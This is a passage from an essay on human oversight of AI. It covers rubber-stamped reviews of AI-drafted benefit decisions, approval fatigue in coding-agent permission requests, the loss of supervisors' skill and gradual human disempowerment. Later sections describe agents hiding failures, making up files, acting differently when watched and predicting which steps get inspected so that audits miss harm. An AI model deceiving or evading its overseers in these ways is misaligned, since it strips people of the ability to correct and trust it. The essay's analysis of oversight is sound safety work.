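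The idea fits an official who is blamed for an AI tool's error when she had to use the tool, didn't choose it, and doesn't set the pace of her work. A law clerk who chooses to use a chatbot and skips the usual citation check had plenty of control, so the idea doesn't apply in that case.

### Forty seconds

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI tool to draft decisions on disability claims. One file has 60 pages, mostly medical evidence, and the tool drafts an 800-word refusal. The log shows that the reviewer opened only the draft and signed it 40 seconds later without changing a word.

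The unchanged draft proves very little, since a careful reviewer would also leave a correct draft alone. The time she spent on it is better evidence. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, she could have read about 160 words, a fifth of the draft. That might be enough if the claim had failed because of a single date on the first page. But this refusal depends on medical evidence she didn't open, so she cannot have reviewed it properly unless she already knew the case, perhaps from interviewing the claimant.

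The auditor should then look at more of her files. If the tool usually gets 5% of its drafts wrong and she had signed 200 in a row without a change, the chance that none of them needed correcting would be less than one in 25,000.

If the review of this file was only a formality, the consequences depend on where the office is.

| Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The office probably made a solely automated decision. It was unlawful unless an exception applies, most likely a law with proper safeguards. |
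| EU AI Act | No breach yet. Once the duties apply, the file would be evidence about the reviewer's training, authority and support, but would not by itself overturn the refusal. |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | There was no meaningful human involvement. Because the claim involves health data, the office needs explicit consent, or a legal basis and a substantial public interest, as well as the usual safeguards. |
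| Canada's directive | At the two lower impact levels, no person had to decide. At the higher levels, the department would have to argue that her signature was a human decision. |
| US federal memo | The draft was almost certainly a principal basis for the refusal, so a federal agency would have to show that it had tested the tool and provided suitable oversight and an appeal. |

The auditor still has to find out why the reviewer spent 40 seconds on the draft. If her colleagues average 12 minutes on similar files, the problem may be hers. But if the office assigns each reviewer 500 drafts in a seven-hour day, she had about 50 seconds for each and was working at roughly the pace her manager had set. She had the legal authority to reject the draft but no realistic chance to learn that she should. If the office disciplined her and kept the quota, her replacement would have just as little time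 to review each draft.

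## What this means for supervising advanced AI

Someone who supervises an AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, has to judge the work while it is still going on, whereas a benefits reviewer with 500 drafts a day at least gets each one as a finished document. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to speed up a website. The agent reads the files, writes a plan, edits the code, runs tests and installs other software, asking her permission before some of these steps. Each request shows her one command, such as deleting a folder, but whether that is safe may depend on what the agent did 20 steps earlier.

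Small risks add up over a long task. If each step has a 0.5% chance of a serious mistake, a 100-step task has a 39% chance of at least one. The finished product may not reveal the mistake. For example, a website can run faster even though the agent has deleted the only backup. This is why Mitchell and colleagues argue that people need to supervise agents as they work. Testing beforehand can't cover every sequence of actions that a flexible system might take.

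### The load of approval requests

An engineer who reviews 400 permission requests a day from an AI agent needs 200 minutes, nearly half her working day, if she spends 30 seconds on each. At five seconds each she needs only 33 minutes, but five seconds is too short to open the file a command would change. If she has an hour, she could spend nine seconds on every request, or three minutes on each of the 20 riskiest and leave the rest to an automatic check. The second option is better only if something can reliably identify the risky requests.

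Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people face too many requests and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to take a particular action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those actions are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that people approve without reading. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to disagree with it. About 62% have also at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands.

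Anthropic also reports an experiment similar to the seeded-error tests described earlier. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check by a separate AI system that reviews each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). About 17% of testers refused the command when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

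Adding a person to the automatic check would have helped very little. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people too.

These figures come from Anthropic and support its decision to make the automatic check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized how late in a session the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who saw it after 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. Even so, the catch rate was only 13.6%, so ordinary users could do three times as well and still miss most dangerous commands.

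People do better when they know they are looking for threats. Players of a browser game about approving agents' commands missed about a third of the threats over 40,000 plays, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The game warned them to expect threats, but they still missed more threats towards the end of a session. The people and commands were different from Anthropic's, so comparing the two results can't show how much the warning helped.

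The software developer Simon Willison points out that the automatic check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to systems already in use.

### How supervision changes with experience

The best usage data on whether people supervise agents less over time comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had completed 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

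Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but not every interruption is a safety check. People most often interrupted Claude to correct it or give it missing technical information (32%), and in another 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who lets an agent run longer also has more time to interrupt each turn. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the tool more from the start, so the figures may not show how any one person changed.

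The evidence for gradual erosion is mixed. Experienced users approve fewer steps, as the hypothesis predicts, but they still intervene. Nobody has published how many of the agent's mistakes the same users catch after 10 sessions and after 750, which would settle the question.

People are also less involved in harder tasks. On Anthropic's service for software developers, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses the automatic check for all his own coding, often with three or four agents working at once. When Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he checks each item himself. This is a sensible way to divide his attention, provided he judges correctly which mistakes will hurt other people.

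AI companies are also supervising agents that help build the next AI systems. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, AI made 91.3% of code changes as of September 2026, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). But only 11.9% of requests to merge a change into the shared code went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the rest, people had to set the direction, correct the AI or rewrite parts of the code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, and said humans remained involved in the parts that were becoming automated.

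The 88% figure shows that people were still doing a good deal of the work, but not how well they checked it. An engineer who told the agent to try again three times would count as involved even if she never read the code, while someone else may have carefully reviewed a change that needed only one instruction. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) proposes a more useful kind of measure, such as tracking whether human review keeps pace with what AI produces.

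The October figures may also soon be out of date. In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in designing, training and debugging its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Competition could push people out of AI research faster than the technology requires. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that the first company to automate AI research could gain a decisive advantage, which gives all AI companies a strong incentive to remove people from the process.

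### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. In their account, the person who wants the job done is also the safety check, and the agent produces more than she can read. She starts to approve requests by habit. Because she no longer does the work herself, she loses track of what the agent is doing and gets out of practice, as Bainbridge's control room operators did.

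Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, which creates a feedback loop that Bainbridge's machines didn't have. If a tired supervisor approves a confident summary without checking it, and the developer counts her approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next version will then be harder to supervise, even though nobody intended that.

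The evidence for these steps varies a great deal:

| Step in the argument | Evidence from people supervising agents | Evidence by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| People pay less attention to each request | Anthropic's experiment and usage data | Flight simulator experiments on complacency |
| They rely on shortcuts | Studies of experienced developers | Chatbot users who take fluent prose or citations as signs of accuracy |
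| They lose track of the work | Developers' own accounts | Research on operators of older automatic systems |
| They lose the underlying skill | Little beyond self-reports | Polish colonoscopy centres; essay writing with AI |
| Careless approvals train agents that are harder to supervise | None | Users' preference for flattering chatbots |

The studies of developers are the most useful direct evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite. Experienced programmers trusted an agent to follow its plan, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This makes the 39% rejection rate for plans less reassuring, because reviewing a plan carefully doesn't help if the agent then does something else. Some developers became so distant from the code that they struggled to find and fix simple problems.

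These findings support the claim that people supervise agents badly, at least in software work. They don't yet support the stronger claim that supervising makes people permanently worse at it, because a tester who stops reading after 50 requests may only need a break. To test the stronger claim, researchers would need to measure how well the same engineers find faults without an agent's help before and after several months of supervising one, and compare them with a similar group who kept writing code themselves.

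One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that agents take actions instead of returning results for a person to evaluate, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The interruption data gives the objection some support, since experienced users seem to develop a different way of supervising, but it doesn't show that they catch more mistakes that way.

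Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees and recommends several tools, but argues that no interface can make up for a reviewer spending a full day on approvals. A third objection is that supervision will become unnecessary as developers learn to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions. The paper replies that nobody has demonstrated this, and that careless approvals would corrupt the training meant to achieve it. The point about training is weaker when developers train a system on something other than users' approval.

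Anthropic's results raise a harder objection, that people may be the wrong choice for some of this work. If software catches 89% of dangerous commands and a person catches 14%, asking the person to approve each command mainly wastes her time. She still has to make decisions the software can't, such as whether the website needed the change. Mitchell and colleagues also want machines to check whatever doesn't require judgment, so the disagreement is mostly about how much would be left for people.

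### What carries over from public agencies

Independent information, time and authority should matter at least as much for people supervising AI agents as they do for staff in a benefits office. Staff in Allegheny County could correct false risk scores because they could open the original records. An engineer who reads only an agent's account of its actions is more like a caseworker who sees only a summary. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing the agent's account with the raw log of its actions. The computer system should write that log, because an agent that can edit it can alter the evidence against it.

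A supervisor can save time by reviewing related changes together after the agent finishes a logical unit of work, but only if she can still undo them. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions on its service for developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about three of the 400 daily actions would need approval beforehand. Spending ten minutes on each of those would take about as long as spending five seconds on each of the 400. But the estimate comes from Claude's classifications, and many small reversible steps can add up to something nobody can undo. A review budget like the one for the benefits office would therefore also need time for a random sample of the other actions.

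A supervisor's authority has to include a practical way to stop the agent. Gaube and colleagues write that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to step in and enough control to do it. A benefits official who takes an hour to think delays one decision, but an agent may take hundreds more actions in that hour. The supervisor therefore needs to be able to pause the agent before investigating, without having to prove that something is wrong.

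This is an inference from evidence about slow, separate decisions to situations where decisions come in a fast stream. No study described here has varied a supervisor's information, time and authority to see which most improves supervision of agents.

### Where the comparison breaks down

**The AI may know more than its reviewer.** Suppose an AI system is right in 99% of yes-or-no cases and an official is right in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 10.8% of cases, and the AI will be right in 11 out of 12 of those disagreements. An official who overrides the AI whenever she disagrees will make decisions much worse, as most of Angelova's bail judges did. Blind re-review also no longer gives a good estimate of the right answer, because the second official is no better than the first.

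Human review can still work when checking an answer is easier than finding it. A person who couldn't write a program can often tell when it gives the wrong result. She may also have information the system lacks, such as how a witness behaved, or have the right to choose between aims. But when nobody can easily test the effects of a long plan, she may have no good reason to trust either the system or her own doubts.

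**Reviewers may see the outcomes of their decisions too late to learn from them.** Virginia's judges could form a view of their risk score over years of cases. Someone who approves a change to how a company trains its AI models may not see the effects until a later model is in wide use. If that takes a year and the company releases a model every three months, it could by then have released four more models trained with the change. Planted errors give faster feedback, but only about the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant.

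**The same error may occur in many institutions at once.** Suppose 50 agencies each build their own tool, and each tool has a 2% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. On average, one agency will have a fault each year, and the other 49 will show what normal results look like. If all 50 buy the same tool, most years will pass without a fault, but in about one year in 50, every agency will have the same fault. Comparing agencies won't reveal it, because none will stand out. But a fault in a shared tool has to be repaired only once, and 50 agencies that pooled their test results would find a rare fault much sooner than any could alone.

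**An AI system could present its work misleadingly.** The false zeros in Allegheny County came from a faulty database query, not an attempt to hide anything from staff. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents hid failures by reporting unsupported results, quietly substituting one source for another, or making up files. An agent that could predict what its supervisor checks might hide a problem where she wouldn't look. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models, the most capable AI systems, are becoming harder to monitor.

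An AI agent might behave differently when it expects to be inspected. This changes how supervisors should check its work, because ordinary quality control assumes that errors don't depend on the inspection. If a supervisor inspects a random 10% of an agent's steps, and the agent would need ten harmful steps to do serious damage, she has a 65% chance of inspecting at least one of them. If the agent can predict which steps she will inspect, that chance could fall to zero. Supervisors can also test the agent's honesty, for example by asking it to summarise a file they have deleted and seeing whether it admits that the file is missing. Passing would be weak evidence of honesty if the agent recognised the test.

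### Gradual disempowerment

Most of the failures described so far affect one office or one product. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many such handovers could together cause people to lose their influence over society, without any AI system seizing power or even behaving badly.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because of votes and consumer choices, but also because governments and companies need people to work, pay taxes, fight and carry out decisions. People have leverage because they can refuse. As AI becomes able to do more of this work, each institution has a reason to use it, and those that hold back risk losing out to competitors. Institutions then depend less on people and have less reason to respond to them, even though people keep their formal rights.

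The losses can then reinforce one another. Companies that need fewer workers gain wealth they can use to influence laws, and AI-written culture can change what people think is worth defending. People may eventually be unable to reverse the process, even if most want to.

Public officials have leverage because they can bend rules or object to them. Doctors in US veterans' hospitals bent the rule on outpatient care, and the compliance officer Colleen Taylor objected to Australia's Robodebt scheme. Her warnings didn't stop the scheme, but an institution that runs on AI agents might have nobody in her position to object. Losing officials' discretion would also have some benefit, since it let Dutch officials give women smaller grants.

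Each handover can be reasonable for the institution that makes it. Suppose 50 agencies share a pool of people who can decide cases without AI. An agency that stops employing them saves money, and it can still hire from the pool if its tool fails. Once 45 agencies have done the same, few people will bother to learn the work, and the pool will be nearly empty. No agency chose that result or included it when calculating its own costs.

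*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, in which someone confronts a major choice and makes it her own, and drifting, in which she enters a new situation through inertia or procedural momentum. A society could drift into relying on AI even if officials signed every document. Drifting can still turn out well, so we can use the distinction to identify what the process lacks, but not to judge the outcome.

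### Objections to the disempowerment argument

States have reversed harmful systems before, which is some reason to expect institutions to adapt. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, Australia refunded Robodebt's victims, and Poland withdrew its profiling program after a court ruling. These reversals required people outside the agency with enough information and power to force a change, and they often came after several years of harm. If courts, journalists and auditors came to rely on the same few AI systems as the agencies they watch, they could still correct ordinary mistakes but might miss the ones they shared with those agencies.

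Handing over judgment does not always mean losing power. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice gets more of what she wants. A family benefits when a more accurate tool approves benefits that a tired official would have wrongly refused, and it has no particular interest in whether a human made the decision. People seem to keep their influence as long as they choose the goals and can change the system that pursues them, so counting automated decisions is a poor way to measure disempowerment. But someone who can't assess the advice, or has no alternative to it, has to hope that it continues to serve her.

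AI could also give ordinary people more influence. A claimant who can't afford a lawyer could use an AI tool to find the error in a refusal and write an appeal. If everyone had a capable advisor that served their interests, those advisors could warn people that they were losing control and help them organise against it. This is probably the most serious challenge to the argument, because it relies on the same technology that is supposed to cause the problem. But good advice to individuals doesn't remove the competitive pressure on them. Every agency director could know that the pool of skilled staff was shrinking and still be unable to maintain it alone. They would need a shared rule or budget, as countries do for other problems that no single actor can solve.

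People also disagree about whether the public's influence depends on being needed. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and governments protect their pensions, which suggests that rights and votes can survive without economic leverage. A defender of the argument can reply that pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who expect to grow old and would resist if a government ignored the law. Nobody has seen what happens to those rights when the state needs hardly anyone's cooperation, so past experience can't settle the question.

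The evidence from public offices does little to settle the argument either, because none of the cases described here measures whether citizens as a whole lost influence. Researchers could test it more directly by following institutions that have handed work to AI and recording what happens when a court, a legislature or the public tells them to change course. It would count against the argument if the institutions could still change the system or do without it about as quickly as before, and in its favour if they increasingly replied that they no longer had the staff or knowledge to do so.
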